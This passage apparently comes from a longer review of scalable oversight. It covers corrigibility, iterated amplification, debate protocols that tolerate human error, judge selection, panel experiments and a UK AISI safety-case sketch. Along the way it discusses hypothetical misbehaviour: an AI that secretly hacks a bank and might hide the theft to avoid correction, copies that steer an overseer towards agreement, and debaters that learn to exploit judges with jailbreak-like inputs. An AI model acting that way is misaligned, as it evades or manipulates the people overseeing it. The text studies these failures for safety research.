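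Christiano applies the same argument to amplification. As the group made up of H and the copies of X becomes more capable, its values may drift. But the group will keep trying to notice and correct this drift, unless the drift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility. He considers this argument an important part of his optimism, though he admits it is informal.

A corrigible system can still do harm. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai imagines asking an AI to make him some money. The AI hacks into his bank without leaving a trace, because it doesn't know this is against his morals. Christiano considers this incompetence, though he would call the AI incorrigible if it had hidden the theft to keep Dai from correcting it. He thinks a competent system would avoid such a mistake, and that the mistake wouldn't be severe enough to prevent later correction.

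Ben's bias is harder to correct this way. Corrigibility reduces the differences between what X does and what Ben wants, but his error about maintenance isn't one of them, so X can defer to him completely and still get the costs wrong. Christiano's definition also includes helping Ben make better decisions, and a system that did this would show him the accounts. But X learns what counts as help from Ben's decisions, so if he ignores every warning about maintenance, X may learn to leave the warnings out. Dai adds that H has to be trying to help the user, so the approach won't work if H is a religious fanatic who puts his own values first.

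Others doubt that training can produce corrigibility at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values. But he expects supervised learning to miss this core, because he thinks deferring to someone else is an unnatural way for a mind to work. Christiano expects a model that learns to reason under human supervision to pick up corrigibility along with other useful habits. He concedes that corrigibility acquired this way can't protect against failures of the learning process.

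Armstrong (2018) argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that, except in a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value. For example, X has to keep Ben informed but can't tell him everything. The facts it puts first may decide his verdict even if they are all true, so X needs some view of what ought to matter to him. Christiano replied that the concept had "definitely not been pinned down yet", and that nobody had a training method they could trust to produce it.

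Hudson has since worked on a narrower version, in which a goal is corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one without losing performance. The method uses the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving up any reward, so it gains nothing by actually resisting them. This would help when people notice that X has gone wrong, but not with a mistake that Ben doesn't notice. X would also accept his mistaken corrections as readily as his good ones.

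### Whether good parts make a good whole

Christiano's proposal also depends on a group of helpful copies being helpful as a group. In 2018 Yudkowsky objected that the group's helpfulness doesn't follow from that of its members, using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. Someone who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so that the room answers questions in Chinese. If the room orders a meal, the person's taste in food has no effect on the order, because the person doesn't know a meal is being ordered. Similarly, well-meaning people who each carry out one small step of a plan can't make the plan good if none of them understands it.

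Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He imagined workers who each exist for one day, arrive knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by evening. He didn't see how any number of them could invent the technique, unless they were mechanically running a program that did the thinking. In that case, they wouldn't know whether the program was using the technique for good or evil.

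Christiano replied that he thought misalignment comes from specific pressures in a system that optimize for the wrong thing, and that he wasn't arguing that a whole inherits the good intentions of its parts. He wants to start with weak agents that don't contain such pressures and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing these pressures. Whether this is possible depends on how far people can divide thinking into parts, and he hoped to settle that question with experiments on simple tasks.

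In the same exchange, Yudkowsky described a neural network that chooses somewhat better Go moves when it runs for longer. You could train a second network to predict the first one's state after 100 steps, continue from there, and repeat. This would produce an excellent player only if the original network would have kept improving with more time. Otherwise, the process settles on whatever opinion the network converges to, because there is no score to show that the opinion is wrong. Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long, but he believes that humans, even if each has little time, "will eventually converge to good enough answers".

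Much of the dispute about bias depends on whether he is right. Amplification could help Ben learn sooner how much maintenance costs if he would eventually discover it himself, but if years of thought would only make him better at defending Design A, amplification will give him a better defence of it. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with the idea of a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but he was much more worried about workers who have a day each and never see the whole problem.

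*The limits of corrigibility* followed an earlier critique in which Armstrong described several ways deliberation could go wrong. One is that a system may be safe only in its present role. For example, a spam filter is harmless while it can't affect which messages people send or receive. Showing that X is safe on today's questions therefore doesn't show that the next X will be safe on larger questions with more options.

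He also pointed out that H will depend on copies of X to summarise evidence and predict the results of each choice. If these copies share a bias and can influence H, they can lead H to almost any decision without lying or conspiring. Selection can also increase their influence. If H runs several copies and stops as soon as one proposes a plan H likes, and X then learns from that copy, a few rounds could produce an X that is extremely good at getting H to agree.

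Finally, a single person's preferences can conflict. Suppose Ben wants low taxes, frequent trains and no demolition, and no design offers all three. He will have to give something up, and his choice may depend on which branch of the tree he reads first. Deliberation could lead him to any of several conclusions, and there may be no unbiased one among them.

Dai replied that the critique had left out corrigibility, and that copies of X that try to keep H in control wouldn't exploit H's weaknesses. This answers the problem of deliberate manipulation better than that of shared bias, because a copy that also considers maintenance trivial will leave it out of an honest summary. Corrigibility also doesn't settle which of his conflicting wishes Ben should give up.

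### How much each person sees

Deliberation can also make things worse if it exposes H to a misleading argument, a risk Christiano discusses in *Universality and security amplification*. If one copy of him behaved destructively on one day in a million, for no particular reason, a group of copies could easily outvote it. But if a clever argument convinced him to sabotage the group's work, showing it to ten copies would lead all ten to do the same. Christiano calls such an input an attack. He proposes that the group divide every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

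William Saunders compared the possible roles of the human in amplification. In what he calls low-bandwidth oversight, each person answers only questions from a limited set, small enough for people to test beforehand. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day for a question and can read as much as that time allows.

Christiano's limit of about 100 million questions is based on how many people could test. One person trying a new question every 30 seconds can test about 200,000 a year, so ten people can test two million. Christiano guesses that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so the team's work would be equivalent to testing at least 20 million random questions. If 100 million random questions included no attacks, you could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100 million are attacks. A tree with a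 million leaf questions of the same kind would then have less than a 3% chance of containing one.

Such a search looks for questions that turn H against the task. It wouldn't catch Ben's view of maintenance, because he gives the wrong figure calmly and in good faith, and a tester would need to know the right figure to notice the error.

Suppose Design B requires the city to demolish 200 homes in an old neighbourhood, and H has to judge whether this is acceptable. The evidence includes 300 pages of testimony from public hearings.

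Under low-bandwidth oversight, nobody reads much more than ten words at a time. Copies of H can find out how many households would have to move, what compensation the law requires, and how many speakers opposed the plan. One resident said, "We'll manage, we always have." A worker who sees only this line will probably count it as consent. A reader of her whole statement would know that the city has already moved her family twice and that she no longer expects officials to listen. H must also judge how much the loss of a neighbourhood matters. If nobody can read the testimony as a whole, H has to rely on general rules that people worked out beforehand.

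Low-bandwidth oversight does make some errors easier to fix. Saunders points out that a table of answers could replace H if the set of possible questions is finite. If each person reviewed 200,000 entries a year, 500 people could review a table of 100 million in a year. If the table wrongly lists maintenance as a minor expense, a reviewer with the accounts can fix the error for all future questions by correcting that entry, but until then it affects every question that relies on the entry.

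Under high-bandwidth oversight, Ben could spend a day with the testimony and would recognise the resignation in the resident's remark. But he would also read a polished submission from the construction company, and might give too much weight to whoever spoke best. His tendency to focus on the initial bill would influence his verdict, and a reviewer couldn't identify the step where it did. If one passage in the submission is especially persuasive to people like Ben, it will persuade every copy of him who reads it, and they may repeat it to others.

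The whole statement gives H the background needed to understand the resident, but a text that long could also be used to manipulate H. As with translation, Christiano hopes that a low-bandwidth group can learn from outside sources, in this case including the residents, to make up for what its members miss.

Dai thinks this only moves the problem. If the system learns from the residents in small pieces, it will miss what they mean, but if it has long conversations with them, it may change their views and then learn the changed views. He also asks why anyone would use amplification here, when the workers add so little that a model could learn from the outside sources directly.

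One commenter wondered whether an intermediate amount of information might be safe enough and still sufficient for the work. Saunders suggests that high-bandwidth oversight could be useful for limited tasks and a limited time, while researchers look for a method that scales. The amount of information could also vary within a question. H could read the residents' statements in full, while other workers check the maintenance figures in small pieces. Someone would still have to decide which parts need a full reading, and that decision could be biased too.

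### Questions outside people's experience

Ben has some idea of what it means to lose a home. He would have much less experience to draw on if the city wanted to test both designs on a million simulated residents and nobody knew whether they could suffer. Reading more testimony wouldn't give him the experience he lacks.

In 2025 Dai raised this kind of problem with Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, in a discussion about using debate to train AI systems. Dai worried that such methods would push human judges "out of distribution", towards questions unlike any they had considered. People handle unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, which is very slow. A judge without time for this may give a confused answer, or a debater may find a strange input that works on the judge as a jailbreak works on a language model.

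Irving broadly shared the concern. He described plans for a protocol that assumes people are usually right about familiar questions and reports uncertainty when a new question differs too much from the familiar ones. He also suggested writing formal rules for part of a subject. People would check the rules against familiar cases, and the system could then rely on them for some unfamiliar cases.

Dai doubted that anyone could become confident in such rules quickly enough. He cited theories of rational choice and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical account of how to predict from evidence) as formal proposals that looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. He knew of no lasting formal solution to a philosophical problem.

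Irving thought that both examples had lasted the way Newtonian physics has. Newton's theory is wrong, but it works over a wide range, and physicists noticed where it failed long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. If AI systems discovered a better theory of ethics but couldn't justify it to us, we might still know roughly where our own theory is reliable, and the AI systems could convince us that a particular question lies beyond its range. The city would then get no answer about the simulated residents, but it would know not to trust its usual rules for them.

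Dai had two replies. First, we can see that our theories fail on some questions, but we can't formally describe the questions on which they are right. An AI that relied on Newtonian physics instead of human judgement for every physics question would be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries. Second, human philosophy is path-dependent, because people who have accepted a wrong idea are hard to talk out of it. He gave the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an example.

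Path dependence challenges Christiano's belief that people eventually converge on good answers. If Ben's conclusion depends on which argument he encountered first, further thought may only make him more certain of it. Dai hopes that humanity can make philosophical progress when left to itself, but he thinks this progress is fragile and probably couldn't withstand much outside pressure. An AI system that searches for arguments people will accept could apply such pressure.

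Another participant thought that Dai was combining two kinds of question. Some have a correct answer that takes a lot of work to find, which causes trouble in technical subjects as well as in philosophy. Others, including questions in ethics and decision theory, have no correct answer, and people have to work out what they want. In the transit comparison, the cost of maintenance is the first kind of question and Anna's discount rate is the second, although she might reject her rate if she learned that a slanted summary had led her to it.

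Irving acknowledged that his approach limits what people can use AI for. It works only if they can do without answers to some questions. If several AI systems are competing and winning requires a better theory that nobody can check, the cautious side will lose. Irving thought there was a reasonable chance of avoiding that situation, but he wasn't confident.

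## Methods for limiting systematic human error

If Ben can't correct his bias by thinking longer, the process around him might still keep it from reaching X. Researchers have proposed voting, better judges, panels, and rules that allow for a certain share of wrong answers. These methods differ mainly in which errors they can remove.

### Voting among copies

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 to deal with a side effect of dividing work. If each copy of X has a 1% chance of going badly wrong and H relies on ten copies, the group goes wrong about 10% of the time, and each further round of amplification adds to the risk. In Christiano's method, three copies discuss the task and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves any number of the three proposals, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

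An ordinary majority vote wouldn't be enough, because an open-ended task can have many acceptable answers and three sound copies may propose three different ones. Suppose each copy fails independently 1% of the time. At least two of the three fail about 0.03% of the time, but exactly one fails about 2.9% of the time. If the other two can't recognise the bad proposal and the group picks a proposal at random, the overall failure rate is still 1%. If they let the bad proposal through in only a tenth of the cases where one copy fails, the rate falls to about 0.3%.

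Tasks with many steps are harder because if the copy whose plan won the vote fails later, the others can take over only if they understand the plan. The copies also spend time arguing instead of working on the task. Christiano therefore expects the method to reduce capability somewhat, and further amplification would have to make up the loss.

The method assumes that failures are rare on every question. A commenter pointed out that if a copy is likely to fail on a question, voting makes failure even more likely, so the method can't correct a bias like Ben's. Christiano treats inputs that cause consistent failure as a separate problem and proposed low-bandwidth oversight to address it.

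### Choosing, training and testing judges

The city could also replace Ben with a better judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, compare this to work on forecasting. Psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later. Irving and Askell hope that similar research could find or train "superjudges" for debates between AI systems.

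Irving and Askell suspect that debate has a threshold. A biased judge who is willing to adjust can reach an unbiased verdict once an honest debater points out the bias. A judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, so training will produce debaters who are good at that. They present this only as an intuition, and the threshold could differ from question to question.

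To find good judges, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. The city could show Ben descriptions of finished transit lines, ask him what each costs to maintain, and compare his estimates with the accounts. His bias would be obvious after a few comparisons.

Some tests for bias don't need a correct answer. Irving and Askell describe a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving some applicants white-sounding names and others African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Researchers don't need to know which applicants deserved an interview to know that the name shouldn't matter. Similarly, they could show Ben the same cost once as a single bill and once as thirty annual bills of equal present value. If his verdict changes, the presentation is influencing him.

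Irving and Askell also list comparisons between judges as a possible way to filter them. This would work badly for a bias that most judges share, because a judge who got maintenance right would look like the outlier.

Some errors come from how people phrase the question. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present believed the liar, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest debater hadn't noticed. In a later debate on another question, a judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but a cleverer judge might also have been fooled in the first.

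It is uncertain whether good judgement in one subject carries over to another. Irving and Askell also stress that researchers have to test judges against skilled liars. Someone who sees through a clumsy human debater may still believe an AI system trained on thousands of debates. Irving and Askell can't rule out that the method will need thousands to tens of thousands of participants and millions of short judgements, which a handful of superjudges couldn't supply.

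### Panels and deliberation

A panel could correct Ben if its other members don't share his bias. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two more specific statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the statements.

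| Whose judgement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Members of discussion groups, debate, before they talked | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Majority vote, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from the judgements of people in the debate and discussion groups, not from new participants. Individually, these people were right about 61% of the time after the debate. A majority vote added only about one percentage point to that and a weighted vote about four, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate. Discussion didn't help on average, and group members were right 62.2% of the time afterwards.

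Because of its balanced design, the human study also didn't test a panel in which nearly everyone starts with the same false belief. Carro and colleagues came closer with language models, whose beliefs they set through instructions. When the judges were all copies of one model and most held the same false belief, voting preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help.

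When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberated, their accuracy fell slightly to 48.1%, though the change could be chance. In panels of seven drawn from several models, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the uniform panels, 16.5% of judges in a correct minority gave up their answer, while only 8.6% of those in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Copies of X would form a uniform panel, so H has reason to be wary when they discuss a question and agree. The mixed panels also had different personas and started out more accurate, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity matters.

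A longer debate can help a judge who lacks knowledge. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiments, a weakened judge who saw a rebuttal to the critic was nearly as accurate as the normal judge who did not. But the weakened judge's verdicts became less reliable at a similar rate during training, as the rebuttal did not stop the debaters from learning to exploit the judge.

### Letting an opponent overrule the human

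In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a debate protocol that tolerates some systematic human error. It assumes that the human is wrong on some questions, that nobody knows which ones, and that there aren't too many of them. The protocol accepts a conclusion only if it would still hold despite such errors.

The protocol treats the human as an oracle, which the debaters can consult but can't look inside. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. The protocol assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ. An advocate argues for a claim, and an opponent argues against it. The opponent picks a set of questions with total probability at most ε under μ. Whenever the debaters consult the human on a question in this set, the opponent may replace the answer with any other. When both debaters play perfectly, the advocate wins only if some argument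 for the claim survives every set of changes the opponent could make.

This works because the human's actual errors are one of the sets the opponent could choose. If a false claim looks true only because of those errors, the opponent can restore the correct answers and win. The opponent doesn't need to know where the human is wrong, because it can win with any change to the answers that defeats the argument.

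Suppose the advocate claims that most lines like Design A cost less than $25 million a year to maintain. Ben reads descriptions of ten comparable lines and answers one leaf question about each: does this line cost less than $25 million a year to maintain? The claim stands if he answers yes for at least six. The ten questions are equally likely under μ and ε is 20%, so the opponent may overrule two answers. Ben's only mistakes are saying yes when the correct answer is no.

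| Lines that really cost less | Ben's yes answers | Yes answers left after two changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 6 | The true claim wins |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | The true claim loses |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | The false claim loses |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | The false claim wins |

The advocate needs eight yes answers instead of six, to allow for two mistakes. With this stricter threshold, a true claim can lose even when Ben makes no mistakes, as the second row shows. In the last row, Ben is wrong about three of the ten lines, which is more than the protocol assumes, so it no longer protects the city. An argument that needed all ten answers to be yes would always lose, because the opponent could change one.

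The opponent's set of questions may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of the opponent to decide whether to overrule each answer. The system resets this copy after every question, so the copy can't adjust its choices as the debate goes on. To enforce the limit, the system draws questions from μ and counts how many the copy would overrule. If ε is 1%, a copy that overrules 40 of 1,000 sampled questions is almost certainly breaking the rule. But the copy has to work out much of its strategy before the debate starts, which could be very hard.

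Irving's result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A realistic opponent could choose only sets of questions it can describe efficiently. He thinks the protocol would still offer some protection in that case, but he isn't confident.

### Which questions to count

The guarantee depends on μ. Irving points out that μ could be the distribution of questions people normally face, or the very different distribution of questions that debaters put to the human once training has made them good at winning. Ben could be right about 99% of everyday questions and wrong about most of the ones that trained debaters choose.

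Both choices of μ cause problems. If μ covers everyday questions, an opponent in a debate about simulated residents could overrule every answer on that subject, because people rarely face such questions. The advocate would almost never win, so the protocol would be safe but useless there. If μ covers the questions that training produces, developers can identify those questions by reading the debates, but Ben's record on ordinary questions gives developers little reason to think he is wrong on at most a share ε of the training questions.

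Wei Dai made a related objection by replacing the human with an imaginary machine that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Suppose a debate is about one program, and μ covers all programs equally. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny share of the total, so the opponent can overrule all of them. The advocate then loses unless it can settle the question without the machine. Dai wasn't sure how well the analogy fits human judges. In the transit example, the advocate had a chance only because μ covered no questions beyond the ten in the debate. If those ten were among 1,000 equally likely questions, an ε of 1% would let the opponent overrule them all.

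### Choosing ε without an answer key

Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment. Many of the questions people most want to ask the human have no source of correct answers to check against.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with more time. If they know μ, they can use these answers to estimate ε. Suppose experts review 200 of Ben's leaf answers and disagree with six. His overall rate of disagreement with them is then about 3%, and could plausibly be as high as 6%. This estimates his error rate only if the experts are right. If they underestimate maintenance as Ben does, they will miss the errors this causes, which are the ones that matter.

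Irving's other suggestion is that developers raise ε until the system can no longer make progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He concedes that this "isn't amazing", but expects developers to set many safety parameters this way. The method finds roughly the highest ε at which the system is still useful, which may be too low to be safe. If alignment research becomes impossible above an ε of 2% and the judges are wrong on 5% of its questions, no value of ε is both safe and useful.

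### Conclusions that tolerate errors

Two mathematical papers from 2026 develop the idea that a conclusion shouldn't depend on every answer being right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the opponent can win by showing that the advocate's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose an advocate claims that 50 out of 99 published papers support an assumption. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, the advocate loses for relying on such a narrow margin.

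If the argument isn't too sensitive, the opponent picks a subclaim at random to dispute. Suppose the advocate says that eight of the ten transit lines are cheap to maintain, but at most five are. At least three of the eight statements are false, so the opponent picks a false one at least 37.5% of the time, and repeated debates will soon expose the advocate. The protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

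*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single model, which proves to a human that it carried out a long computation correctly. The human checks only a few of the judgements the computation relied on. This works if changing up to a fraction ε of the judgements would not change the conclusion. In one version, the human checks on the order of 1/ε judgements, or about a hundred if ε is 1%.

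Both papers take the human's answer as the standard of correctness, so their protocols can catch a model misreporting what Ben would say, but can't catch Ben's own errors. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with errors that depend on the wording or the person, but not with a shared bias.

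### From debate to amplification

These protocols are for debate, but debate and amplification have a similar structure. Both replace the complete tree of questions, with a human at every leaf, because that tree is too large to run. A debate follows one path through the tree and relies on the debaters' skill at predicting the other paths, while amplification relies on distillation.

Either method is safe only if the full computation would give safe answers and training reproduces them closely enough. A shared bias can make those answers unsafe before training begins. If everyone answering the leaf questions underestimates maintenance, the full tree will recommend Design A, and so will a model trained to reproduce its answers perfectly. Better debaters or more exact distillation can't correct this error.

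Irving mentions that developers could keep an existing debate protocol and change the underlying computation so that it tolerates errors. This option applies most directly to amplification. H could accept the claim about maintenance only with eight yes answers, as in the example, and X would learn from the stricter verdicts. Debate's opponent is harder to carry over, because copies of X in the 2018 version answer H's questions, and their training doesn't reward them for finding the answers that would do the most damage if wrong. H could ask a copy to look for those answers, but only while producing the training answers, because X doesn't keep the tree afterwards.

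Findings about people should transfer more easily. Irving and Askell expect lessons about structuring debates to help partly with amplification, and vice versa. A test that reveals Ben's bias as a judge of debates would also be useful before he supervises X.

### Good human input in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI published a sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that is trained through debate and does AI research inside a company. One of its key assumptions is good human input, which means that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people are actually asked in the debates.

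A model that simulates human judges would decide most of the debates, so debate relies on two assumptions: the humans have limited systematic error compared with the truth, and the simulation has limited systematic error compared with the humans. Amplification makes the same two assumptions about H and the human predictor H'. An accurate H' that has learned from Ben satisfies only the second.

UK AISI suggests using trial debates to support the claim about humans. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, though people who judge proofs well may not judge research plans well. In subjects without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss ones they don't know about. Nobody has established how much systematic error would be acceptable. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

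The full computation could also be wrong even if there are no mistakes at the leaves. A debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and judges who each see only one subclaim wouldn't notice. For example, "maintenance" might include replacing track in a question about Design B but not in one about Design A, which would make the comparison wrong even though each answer was correct. Some debate protocols penalise such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch is meant for, does not.

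One remedy in the sketch is to let debaters block kinds of claims on which people tend to be biased. This helps with biases that someone has already noticed, but the system can't use the blocked claims. Irving and Askell had gone further in 2019, describing "our most powerful intervention" as giving up on questions that people can't judge well and stopping AI systems from pretending to answer them.

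The sketch relies on such limits. It assumes that a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster, and because nobody can tell where the human judgements fail, it treats every remaining error as if it had the worst possible consequences. It also excludes questions that involve value judgements. The agent could estimate the cost of replacing track, but choosing between discount rates of 2% and 6% would be outside its scope.
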